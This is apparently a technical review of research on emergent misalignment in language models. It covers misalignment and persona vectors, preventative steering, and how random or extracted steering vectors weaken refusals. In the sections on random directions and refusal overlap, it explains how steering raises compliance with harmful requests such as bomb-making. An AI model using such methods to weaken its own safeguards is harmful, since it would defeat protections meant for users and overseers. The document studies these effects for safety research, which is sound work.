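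The weak point is the search that found the toxic persona latent. This latent came out best among 1,000 candidates, which were already the ones that fine-tuning had activated most. The natural control would be to repeat the same steering and selection with 1,000 latents drawn at random from the dictionary. The researchers instead used random latents to judge whether the directions of the ten finalists were unusually similar to one another, and found that they were, though not equivalent.

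Several of the other nine finalists respond to sarcasm, and steering with different latents produces different kinds of misbehaviour. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's mixture of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent. So misalignment has several directions in GPT-4o too, even if one of them has the largest effect.

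### Shared attention heads

Two models could represent misalignment along the same direction but compute it differently. Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. Each layer of this model has 16 attention heads that work in parallel. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the misalignment direction.

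Of the 368 heads before that layer, three were among the top five in all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be below one in a thousand. But random selection is a weak baseline, because all three models started from the same weights and the researchers estimated all three directions from the same 50 answer pairs, which the medical model had generated.

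Their behavioural test is stronger. As each model wrote 144 answers, 16 to each of nine questions, they replaced the outputs of its own top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads per model.

| Training data | Misaligned, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
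| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In every model, the selected heads did better than all ten random sets, and the number of coherent answers rose slightly. With ten random sets, the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value for each model is 1/11, or about 0.09. The three results support one another, but multiplying their p-values would overstate the evidence because the selected sets share three heads. Each dataset also had only one training run.

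Haseeb and Tahir matched the random sets to the selected set on the number of heads in each layer, but not on how much fine-tuning had changed the heads' outputs. If the change is concentrated in a few heads, replacing five others does little, much as ablating a random direction does. Testing random sets with an equally large total change would show whether the selected heads matter for misalignment in particular or are just the ones that fine-tuning changed most.

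### Where the direction stops transferring

The fine-tuned models in Soligo and colleagues' transfer test were all trained on bad advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) also extracted directions from models trained on other formats, and found much less agreement. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the medical and financial directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 across layers, but the average for the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Part of this difference comes from the format of the training data. When the researchers rewrote the bad medical advice as code and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.46.

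Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code, a different format, raised it to 15.28%.

This result shows that removing a misalignment direction found in one fine-tuned model does not always suppress misalignment in other versions of the same model. It is less clear why the rate rose, because the comparison included no placebo direction. The insecure-code direction may also have encoded something about code, and removing that may have disturbed the model, or removing any prominent direction might have had a similar effect.

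Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads from the training data to nearby questions. They measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the average training question in the original model's activations, before harmful training. Across 12 fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73, so nearer questions tended to draw more harmful answers. They averaged scores within groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer for each model, which somewhat inflates the correlation. Still, the original models showed almost no such correlation.

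They also take this pattern as evidence against the persona explanation. When they instructed four models to behave maliciously, the average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 when the same models were fine-tuned on insecure code. But the correlations varied considerably between models. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so for that model the test doesn't distinguish a persona from the effect of training.

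A direction that suppresses misalignment might also predict it. Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to the end of them. These changes largely preserved the questions' meaning but considerably changed how harmful the answers were. They compared predictions from the mean-difference direction with those from a direction they had fitted by regression to harmfulness scores on the 822 questions. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual harmfulness.

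| Model and training data | Random endings: mean difference | Random endings: fitted | Paraphrases: mean difference | Paraphrases: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | −0.06 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The mean-difference direction predicted well in only one of the six cases. The fitted direction predicted better, as expected, because regression on harmfulness scores optimises for this task, but even its correlations were only moderate. These poor predictions don't contradict the ablation results. Misbehaviour may require some activity along a direction even though the amount of activity poorly predicts how badly the model will behave on a particular prompt. Using the direction to detect misbehaviour, as well as to suppress it, would require separate validation.

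### A control vector from secure code

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a vector can induce misalignment, not whether removing it helps, and they included something close to a placebo direction. They obtained the vector by running a fine-tuned model and its original on the same prompts, without answers, and averaging the difference in activations. They then added three times this vector to the original model at a few middle layers, while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer.

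In Qwen3.5-27B, a vector from insecure-code training raised the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent from 0% to 23.32% on StrongREJECT (313 harmful requests) and from 0% to 35.33% on HEx-PHI (300 similar requests). When the researchers repeated the whole procedure with 6,000 examples of secure code, the resulting vector produced no harmful answers on either set, and all but one of the 613 answers were coherent. So neither training on code nor the extraction method is enough to produce a harmful vector.

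The secure-code control has two weaknesses. Cao and colleagues multiplied both vectors by three but did not equalise their lengths, so if secure code changed the activations less, the control was a weaker intervention. They also tested the secure-code vector only at layers 22 to 25, the range that had worked best of the four they tried with the insecure-code vector. In those trials, the insecure-code vector's effect varied widely with the choice of layers, from 33.55% harmful answers at layers 22 to 25 to 14.38% at layers 21 to 24 and 0.32% at layers 24 and 25. A secure-code vector of equal length, tested at all four ranges, would be a fairer control.

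The secure-code model gave harmful answers to 9.90% of the StrongREJECT requests and 15.00% of those in HEx-PHI, although its vector produced none. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards, and the average difference in activations did not capture this, at least at that strength and those layers. Both benchmarks measure compliance with openly harmful requests, whereas Betley and colleagues' questions are mostly innocent. Some random vectors also increase this kind of compliance, so the insecure-code vector needs to be compared with random vectors of the same length.

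## Persona vectors as a way to subtract traits and to prevent them in training

Soligo and colleagues had to make a model misbehave before they could extract a misalignment direction from it. The method that Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Persona Vectors* needs only a trait's name and a plain-language description. They take an ordinary chat model's activations when it is instructed to act out the trait, subtract its activations when it behaves normally, and call the difference a persona vector. Their main examples are evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts).

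Persona vectors can be used to suppress a trait in two ways. The first subtracts the trait's vector from a fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers. The second, called preventative steering, adds the vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards.

### From a description to a vector

An automated pipeline turns the trait description into questions and pairs of contrasting system prompts, which are instructions a model reads before a conversation. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists a prompt for evil that begins "You are a Evil assistant" and asks for answers that show malice and focus on causing suffering, while its counterpart begins "You are a helpful assistant" and asks for ethical answers that promote human wellbeing.

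Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) used the procedure in *Shifting the Gradient* and describe the remaining steps. The model answers each question under both kinds of prompt. A second model scores each answer for evil from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep a pair only if the evil answer scores at least 50 and the neutral one scores below 50. They then compute a difference-of-means vector for every layer from the kept answers. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), a sweep over layers then selects the one where steering works best, such as layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The vector is not rescaled, so a coefficient of 1 adds the full average difference between evil and neutral answers.

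The neutral side of the contrast varies between traits. For evil and hallucination, Grant and colleagues contrasted the trait with plain helpfulness, but for sycophancy they also instructed the model to do the opposite. A coefficient of 1 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for every trait.

The procedure fails when a model refuses to express the trait. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gave 1,000 answers under the evil prompts, nearly all of them refusals, and the judge rated none of them evil. Grant and colleagues extracted a direction from these answers, but it separated refusals from normal answers, and steering with it produced incoherent text. They got a working vector by running Qwen3-4B on 759 pairs of answers written by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) similarly reports that a persona vector from a related fine-tuned model can supply a direction that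 the standard procedure fails to extract. A failed extraction therefore doesn't show that the model has no direction for the trait.

### Two ways to suppress a trait

Chen and colleagues found that subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reversed the unwanted changes but also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Preventative steering limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU. In a preliminary test, they added the evil vector with a coefficient of 3 while training a model on correct medical advice. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU, compared with 72.4 before fine-tuning and 68.8 after the same fine-tuning without the vector.

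Chen and Arditi (2025) compared the two methods again in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 conversations. Training a model on true but unfamiliar facts is much like training it on invented ones, so the model also hallucinated more. They chose coefficients that brought the hallucination score, averaged over 200 answers, back to its original level of about 20.

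| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 6% |
| Trained, no steering | – | 93% |
| Trained, vector subtracted afterwards | 2.0 | 37% |
| Trained with preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Preventative steering kept far more of what the training was meant to teach than subtraction did, though its 14-point loss isn't trivial. Subtraction also lowered MMLU accuracy, which preventative steering preserved.

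Chen and Arditi did not test a random vector or a vector for an unrelated trait. *Persona Vectors* also mainly compares the two methods with each other and with unsteered models. These comparisons show which method reduces the model's general capabilities less, but not whether another vector of the same length would have worked as well.

### Why adding the trait can leave less of it in the weights

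Chen and colleagues liken preventative steering to a vaccine. Training on evil answers pushes the model's activations in the evil direction, because that shift makes the answers easier to predict. If the researchers create the shift themselves by adding the evil vector to the activations during training, the weights don't need to change to produce it.

A toy calculation makes this more precise. Let a be the component along the evil direction that the weights produce, and ε the amount that steering adds. Suppose the model predicts the training answers best when the total is 4, with loss

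L = ½ (a + ε − 4)²

Gradient descent then pushes a by an amount proportional to 4 − a − ε. An ordinary model starts at a = 1.

| Added by steering (ε) | Loss at the start | First push on a | Value of a after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | +3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

With ε = 3, steering adds exactly as much evil as fitting the training data requires, so training does not change the weights. With ε = 5, steering adds too much, and training shifts the weights away from evil to compensate. Once the researchers remove the vector, the model is less evil than it was before training. By the same reasoning, steering away from evil during training should leave the model more evil afterward.

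Grant and colleagues looked for this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 4,681 strongly evil answers as training data. They measured the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations at layer 20. The cosine was 0.0122 without steering, which is a push towards evil, and fell to −0.0214 with a steering coefficient of 2, which is a push away from evil. Training with the vector lowered the model's own activations along the evil direction by 7.0 units relative to the original model, while ordinary fine-tuning raised them by 5.7.

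The loss also behaved roughly as in the toy example. By the chain rule, its slope as the coefficient grows is

dL/dε = Σₜ (∇L at token t) · v

where v is the evil vector, so the loss stops falling exactly where the total push along v changes sign. In the experiment the loss was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, and the average cosine changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. But the protection kept growing well beyond that point. The evil score after training was 63.3 with a coefficient of 1, 33.3 with 2 and 2.8 with 9. The vaccine explanation, that steering relieves the weights of work, therefore covers only small coefficients. At the larger ones that protect best, training actively works against the added vector.

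Grant and colleagues also intervened on the gradient, without any steering. For one epoch (a single pass through the data), they forced the gradient's component along the evil vector to push the model away from evil at every layer. The evil score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 after normal training. Forcing the component the other way while training on harmless answers gave a score of 97.7, although forced amplification badly damaged coherence. The same manipulations along a random direction left the score between 91 and 92.

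However, deleting the component barely helped, leaving the score at 89.6. The model could evidently become evil without being pushed directly along the evil vector. This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that two nearly orthogonal vectors can both induce misalignment. The toy example has only one direction, so it leaves out part of how the trait is learned.

### Random and unrelated vectors

Grant and colleagues also ran controls for preventative steering. They repeated the training on evil answers but replaced the evil vector with either a random Gaussian vector or a sycophancy vector, each rescaled to the evil vector's length.

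| Vector added during training | Evil score afterwards | Share of the unprotected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 100% |
| Evil, coefficient 2 | 33.3 | 36% |
| Sycophancy, same length | about 87 | 95% |
| Random, same length | about 90 | 98% |

Because this comparison used only one random vector, the main evidence is the size of the gap, nearly 57 points. A second comparison, in Qwen3-4B, also favoured the trait vector over a random one. A vector for talking like a pirate lowered the pirate score from 95.2 to 2.5, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 89.2. Neither comparison measures how much the results would vary with the choice of random vector or the training seed.

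The random vector had the same length as the evil vector and also disturbed the model's predictions by about the same amount, which made it a fairer control. Before any training, the evil vector raised the model's average loss on the training answers from 3.703 to 3.968, and the random vector raised it to 3.938. Only the evil vector protected the model, which is good evidence against the idea that any disturbance during training would do so.

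The sycophancy vector is only a rough control, because sycophancy is another undesirable trait rather than a neutral one. Further tests suggest the evil vector isn't specific to evil. At a coefficient of 5, it lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2 in models trained on sycophantic answers. The sycophancy vector at the same coefficient lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4, although the two vectors have similar lengths.

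In another test, Grant and colleagues checked whether a protected model can still learn harmless things from the same data. They rewrote every evil answer in capital letters, so that the data contained both the evil trait and a harmless habit of writing in capitals.

| Coefficient of the evil vector | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
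| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

A coefficient of 1 reduces the evil trait by about a third and has almost no effect on how well the model learns the capitals. At 3, the model mostly fails to learn either. Strong preventative steering seems to keep the model from learning much of what the training answers contain. MMLU would not detect this because it tests what the model already knew. The drop in accuracy on new facts from 93% to 79% may be a milder case of this effect.

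The measured protection also depends on the system prompt used at evaluation. When Grant and colleagues changed that prompt, the evil score of the model trained with preventative steering fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the unprotected model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Some of the evil behaviour that remained after preventative steering therefore depended on the prompt used in training.

Preventative steering can remove a trait as well as prevent it. When a model already trained to be strongly evil was trained further on evil data, its evil score ended 61.0 points lower with the vector than without it.

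### Screening the training data

A persona vector can also help researchers judge a dataset before they train on it. Chen and colleagues compare each answer in the dataset with the answer the original model would have given to the same prompt. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the average activations for the two answers and v̂ is the persona vector scaled to length one, the projection difference is

ΔP = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ) · v̂

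ΔP is about zero for a dataset of the model's own answers, and high along the evil vector for a dataset of evil answers, since the model would have answered differently. Subtracting bᵢ matters because some prompts elicit a trait from the model whatever answers the dataset contains, and training on answers the model would already give changes little.

Across their datasets, ΔP predicted how strongly the model showed each trait after fine-tuning. A related measure, the shift in the model's activations along the persona vector during fine-tuning, correlated with the matching trait at 0.76 to 0.97. For this measure, Chen and colleagues did report an unrelated-trait control, in which correlations between one trait's vector and another trait's score ranged from 0.34 to 0.86. The matching vector predicts better, but the upper end of the control range is high. Bad datasets often induce several traits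 at once. Training on mistaken answers to maths problems, for example, made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate, so a vector for a different trait can still predict which datasets will do harm.

*Persona Vectors* also tests the screen on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of real conversations. Training on the samples with the highest ΔP produced more of the trait than training on random samples, and training on those with the lowest usually produced less. The pattern held after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait, so the vector picked up something a reader would miss. The comparison with random samples shows that selecting by ΔP matters. Ranking the conversations along random directions, or along the vector for an unrelated style, would show whether the effect depends on this particular vector.

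### Other traits and other models

How well preventative steering works depends heavily on the trait. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Grant and colleagues completely blocked pirate speech, Spanish and capital letters with a coefficient of 2. The hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0 with a coefficient of 9, and it barely changed in Qwen3-4B. For evil, the results on other models were also weaker, at strengths chosen so that the models could still learn a harmless habit. The score fell from 92.6 to 62.5 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and from 90.9 to 55.8 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

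*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble reducing hallucination. Tang and colleagues used the original extraction pipeline on three models, with coefficients up to 3 and one training run per setting. Hallucination stayed at 70% or above in all three models, and at 94.6% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and Arditi returned hallucination to its original level, but they steered at every layer and trained on true facts. Grant, Tang and their colleagues steered at one layer and trained on answers that displayed the trait. Either difference could explain the different results.

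Persona vectors carry over fairly well within a model family. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted them from early versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B. A vector extracted 0.22% of the way through pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) could still steer the finished chat model, although its cosine similarity with the final vector was only about 0.3. Most traits behaved similarly in the open model Apertus-8B, but early evil vectors had almost no effect on its chat version. The researchers ran random and shuffled controls for these steering effects, which involve inducing a trait rather than preventing it.

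Bas and Novak (2025) surveyed the widest range of behaviours in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They extracted vectors for 50 behaviours from Llama 3.1 8B and added each vector at layer 15 to induce the corresponding behaviour. The table compares the average trait scores from steering with those from asking the same model to behave that way.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
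|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. As they raised the steering coefficient from 1 to 20, trait scores rose to a peak at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence declined steadily towards zero. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. The separation between the positive and negative examples didn't predict how well a vector would steer (correlation −0.045), so it can't be used to choose vectors in advance. They didn't test random directions, so their results don't show whether coherence fell because of the persona vectors in particular or because any large vector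 would lower it.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests whether vectors for critical roles, extracted without reference to sycophancy, can reduce sycophancy in Gemma and Qwen models, and compares them with ten random unit vectors at the same coefficient. It finds that the role vectors work about as well as one extracted specifically for sycophancy, which is another reason not to treat successful suppression as proof that a vector represents the trait.

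Preventative steering can also change behaviours it was not meant to target. When Tang and colleagues added the hallucination vector during training, the success rate of harmful requests on the HarmBench test fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most of the change came at coefficients that left hallucination above 96%. The sycophancy vector had smaller and inconsistent effects. The HarmBench rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama, and compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. MMLU scores hardly changed in any of these runs.

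The hallucination vector may overlap with whatever governs refusal. Or, since training on the hallucination data weakened the models' refusals, the vector may only have kept them from learning that part of the data, as the evil vector did with capital letters. Tang and colleagues did not test random vectors. Training on the same data with random vectors of equal length would show how much of the change in refusals an arbitrary vector can produce.

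## Random directions that themselves make models less safe

Adding a random vector to a model's activations while it answers can weaken its refusals. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added fixed random vectors to the activations of open chat models and gave them harmful requests that the unsteered models always refused. Compliance rose from 0% to 2–27%, depending on the model. They lowered this range to 1–13% in a revised version from February 2026.

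### A thousand random vectors

The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon-H1, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The requests were the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories such as fraud, malware and harassment. The researchers drew Haar-random directions of length one and multiplied each by

α = c μ

where μ is the average length of the model's activations at the chosen layer, and c ranged from 0.25 to 2. They added the result at a single layer, to nearly every token of the request and the answer.

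Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer gave harmful help with the request. Incoherent and repetitive answers always counted as safe. People checked 100 answers from Llama-3.1-8B that the judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with 94 of the verdicts. They did not look for harmful answers the judge had missed, so the true rates could be higher.

At c = 0.75, a random vector changes the activation substantially. The vector is nearly orthogonal to the activation, so adding it lengthens the activation by a factor of √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 and turns it by about 37 degrees. But Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU at this strength, so a researcher who tested only general knowledge would have concluded that the vectors were harmless.

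In the main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 random vectors per model on all 100 requests, at the middle layer. Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of cases at c = 0.75, and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8% at c = 0.5. Llama's rate was 13% for fraud and 0.1% for sexual content. Stronger vectors could raise compliance further. On one request for bomb-making instructions, 18% of random vectors made Llama comply at c = 2, while Falcon3-7B peaked at 3% at c = 0.75 because stronger vectors made it incoherent.

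The vectors also differed in their effects, so any single one would have been a poor baseline. Of the 1,000 vectors, 387 made Llama comply with at least five requests.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Compliance again averaged 4.6%, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because they added the random vectors at the middle layer, where such vectors do more damage than in later layers. When both kinds were added at the same layer and strength, the autoencoder's directions produced 1 to 4 percentage points more compliance with the bomb-making request than random ones.

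Many of the most harmful directions had innocuous labels, such as "brand identity". The worst, which represents modal verbs, made the model comply with 35 of the 100 requests, while 183 of the 1,000 directions failed on every request. If all the directions had been equally harmful, at most about 10 would have failed on every request. Some directions are therefore more dangerous than others, but even the dangerous ones fail on most requests, so testing a few requests can't reliably identify them.

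### Three arms instead of two

Since random vectors have effects of their own, an experiment on suppression needs an unsteered arm as well as a random arm. Suppose researchers subtract a misalignment vector from a fine-tuned model, repeat the experiment with 19 random vectors of the same length, and get these results:

| Condition | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Compliance with harmful requests |
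|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30% | 1% |
| Random vectors, average | 24% | 6% |
| Extracted vector subtracted | 10% | 6% |

The extracted vector lowers misalignment by 20 percentage points. Random vectors, used as a control, lower it by 6, so only the remaining 14 points are evidence for the extracted direction.

The last column shows why the unsteered arm is also needed. Steering with the extracted vector raised compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 6%, but this increase doesn't show up when the vector is compared only with random ones. The choice of direction may not be the cause, but the steered model is still less safe.

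The comparison with the unsteered model also matters for the target behaviour. If random vectors had raised misalignment from 30% to 40% and the extracted vector had left it at 30%, misalignment would have been 10 points lower with the extracted vector than with the random ones, without any suppression.

Tests for emergent misalignment use mostly innocent questions, so they can miss that a model has become less likely to refuse harmful requests. A vector meant to suppress misalignment therefore needs a separate test on harmful requests. It also needs a test on harmless requests, because a vector that made the model refuse everything would score very well on the harmful ones.

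### Why random planes did so little

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, report what looks like the opposite result. Instead of adding a vector, they rotate the activation within a fixed plane. The plane contains the refusal direction (the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions) and a second direction that captures how the refusal direction varies between layers. If p is the part of an activation h that lies in the plane, rotating it to the angle θ gives

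h′ = h − p + ‖p‖ e(θ)

where e(θ) is the vector of length one at that angle in the plane. The rotation preserves the activation's length and everything outside the plane. As the angle went through a full circle, the models changed from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again. When Vu and Nguyen used a random plane instead, the rotation had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters.

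The reason may be that a rotation can move an activation by at most 2‖p‖, where p is the part of the activation that lies in the plane of rotation. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, a random plane contains on average 2/4,096 of an activation's squared length. This makes ‖p‖ about 2.2% of the activation's length, so the rotation moves the activation by at most about 4.4% of its length. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors moved it by 75% at c = 0.75, about 17 times as far.

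Vu and Nguyen rotated activations before every attention and MLP layer, which gives small changes more chances to add up. However, they rotated only activations with a positive component along the plane's first direction. If that direction is random, about half the activations will, on average, stay unchanged.

Strength therefore probably explains most of the difference, although the type of intervention determines how strong it can be. A random plane is a weak control because it contains almost none of the activation, and ablating a random direction is weak for the same reason. Rotating every activation by 37 degrees towards a random direction could test whether strength explains the difference. This would match the turn produced by a random vector at c = 0.75 without lengthening the activation. The models normalise the length of activations before each attention and MLP layer, as Vu and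 Nguyen point out, so the missing change in length may not matter much.

The two results may be compatible. Vu and Nguyen tested 104 harmful instructions, and complying with 4.6% of them would mean answering about five. That could be described as "little to no effect" compared with a rotation that switches refusal on and off.

Another apparently reassuring result has a similar limitation. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering changes 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B, at strengths that kept the text from degenerating. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 on a scale from 1 to 4. But Ong and colleagues averaged over six sets of prompts, and only one set contained borderline-harmful requests. If a random vector turned 4.6% of the answers in that set from full refusal to full compliance,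 the average refusal score would move by

3 × 0.046 / 6 = 0.023

Their experiment could not detect effects smaller than about 0.10, so it would have missed a loss of refusals as large as the one in Llama.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific reason why extracted vectors can damage refusals: some point partly away from the refusal direction. They extracted difference-of-means vectors for traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and openness in six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. They then measured how often the steered models gave unsafe answers to JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, both as written and inside two simple templates designed to discourage refusal.

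Without a template, steering usually changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. With a template, steering raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. The effect was hard to predict from the trait's name. For example, steering towards self-awareness made models less safe, while steering towards hostility to LGBTQ people made them more likely to refuse harmful requests.

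The cosine between the steering vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. For each vector, Li, Fastowski and colleagues calculated how much the rate of unsafe answers rose per unit of steering strength, using the template with the clearest effects. The correlation between this slope and the cosine was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but 0.15 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the slope was about 12.5 percentage points higher for each 0.1 decrease in the cosine.

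The refusal direction runs from harmless to harmful instructions. The proposed mechanism is that adding a vector with a negative cosine to this direction makes the representation of a harmful request in later layers more like that of a harmless one. According to *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors learned from benign data, such as examples of JSON formatting, similarly move harmful prompts towards the representations of benign ones and make the usual opening words of a refusal less likely.

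In the three models Ong and colleagues tested, by contrast, the cosine with the refusal direction did not predict the measured effect on refusal. One of these was Qwen2.5-7B, for which Li, Fastowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.92. The results may differ because overlap with the refusal direction matters most when a model is close to complying. Ong and colleagues averaged over mostly ordinary prompts, while the strong correlations come from harmful requests in a template that had already weakened the model's refusals.

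Cosines also have a more general limitation. They are symmetric, so they can't capture differences between the effect of steering towards A on B and the effect of steering towards B on A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

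### Removing the harmful component

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage, removing the refusal component from the steering vector should undo it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested this on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, and compared it with a correction they call CAST. CAST learns a direction to project out of the steering vector so that the steered model refuses harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one. The optimisation also limits how much the steering effect may change and penalises extra refusals of harmless requests. The table gives the average rate of unsafe answers across the steering vectors and seven jailbreak settings.

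| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| CAST | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid 45% of the damage in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 13% in Qwen2.5-7B and 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine with the refusal direction may therefore predict the damage without explaining most of it, perhaps because the refusal direction accompanies other directions that do more of the harm. Li and Kasneci take a similar view, citing evidence that several independent directions control refusal.

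CAST did much better and largely preserved the steering effect, so the useful and harmful effects of these vectors are at least partly separable. But CAST may not have found the original cause of the damage, because its optimisation also rewards refusing more often than the unsteered model does. Qwen2.5-7B was considerably safer with the corrected vector than with no steering, so the correction must have done more than remove a harmful component.

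### Can overlap explain the random vectors?

Overlap with the refusal direction probably explains little of the damage from random vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical cosine between a random vector and the refusal direction is about 1/64. The vectors are long, so at c = 0.75 this overlap still moves the activation along the refusal direction by about 1.2% of the activation's length. About half of the random vectors push towards refusal, but the unsteered model already refused everything, so only the other half could raise the compliance rate and their effects would not cancel out in the average. Small cosines alone therefore don't show that the overlap is unimportant.

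Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoder directions provide better evidence on whether overlap with the refusal direction causes the damage. Among the 30 most harmful, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.027, and for the worst it was only 0.005. If overlap caused the damage, the cosines should share a sign, but of the seven directions listed individually, four have positive cosines and three have negative ones. They made this check only for autoencoder directions. A more direct test would check whether the cosine of each of the 1,000 random vectors predicts how many requests that vector gets the model to answer.

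A vector that is orthogonal to the refusal direction at the layer where researchers add it could still affect that direction in later layers, because the layers in between are nonlinear. Ong and colleagues used only unsteered text to estimate how a steering vector's effect passes from the steered layer to later ones. With this estimate, they correctly predicted whether a large side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68–78% of cases. Cosines between steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

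Random vectors could also weaken refusal by dilution, which requires no overlap with the refusal direction. At c = 0.75, adding a random vector makes the activation 1.25 times as long. The normalisation before the next layer then shrinks the original activation, including any refusal signal, to about 80% of its usual size. An extracted vector of the same length would have a similar effect, so a comparison with random vectors would account for it. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because it would be much the same for every random vector, and different vectors broke the model's refusals on different requests. Measuring the refusal component in later layers, for random vectors that led to compliance and for those that didn't, would help show whether the refusal direction is involved at all.

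## Transplanting, removing and steering away from a persona direction in Qwen2.5

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested four interventions using a persona direction, each with a random control. They added the direction to models with no harmful training, ablated it from a misaligned model, steered away from it during fine-tuning, and ablated it throughout fine-tuning. Steering away from it during fine-tuning roughly doubled the misalignment rate, while both kinds of ablation lowered it.

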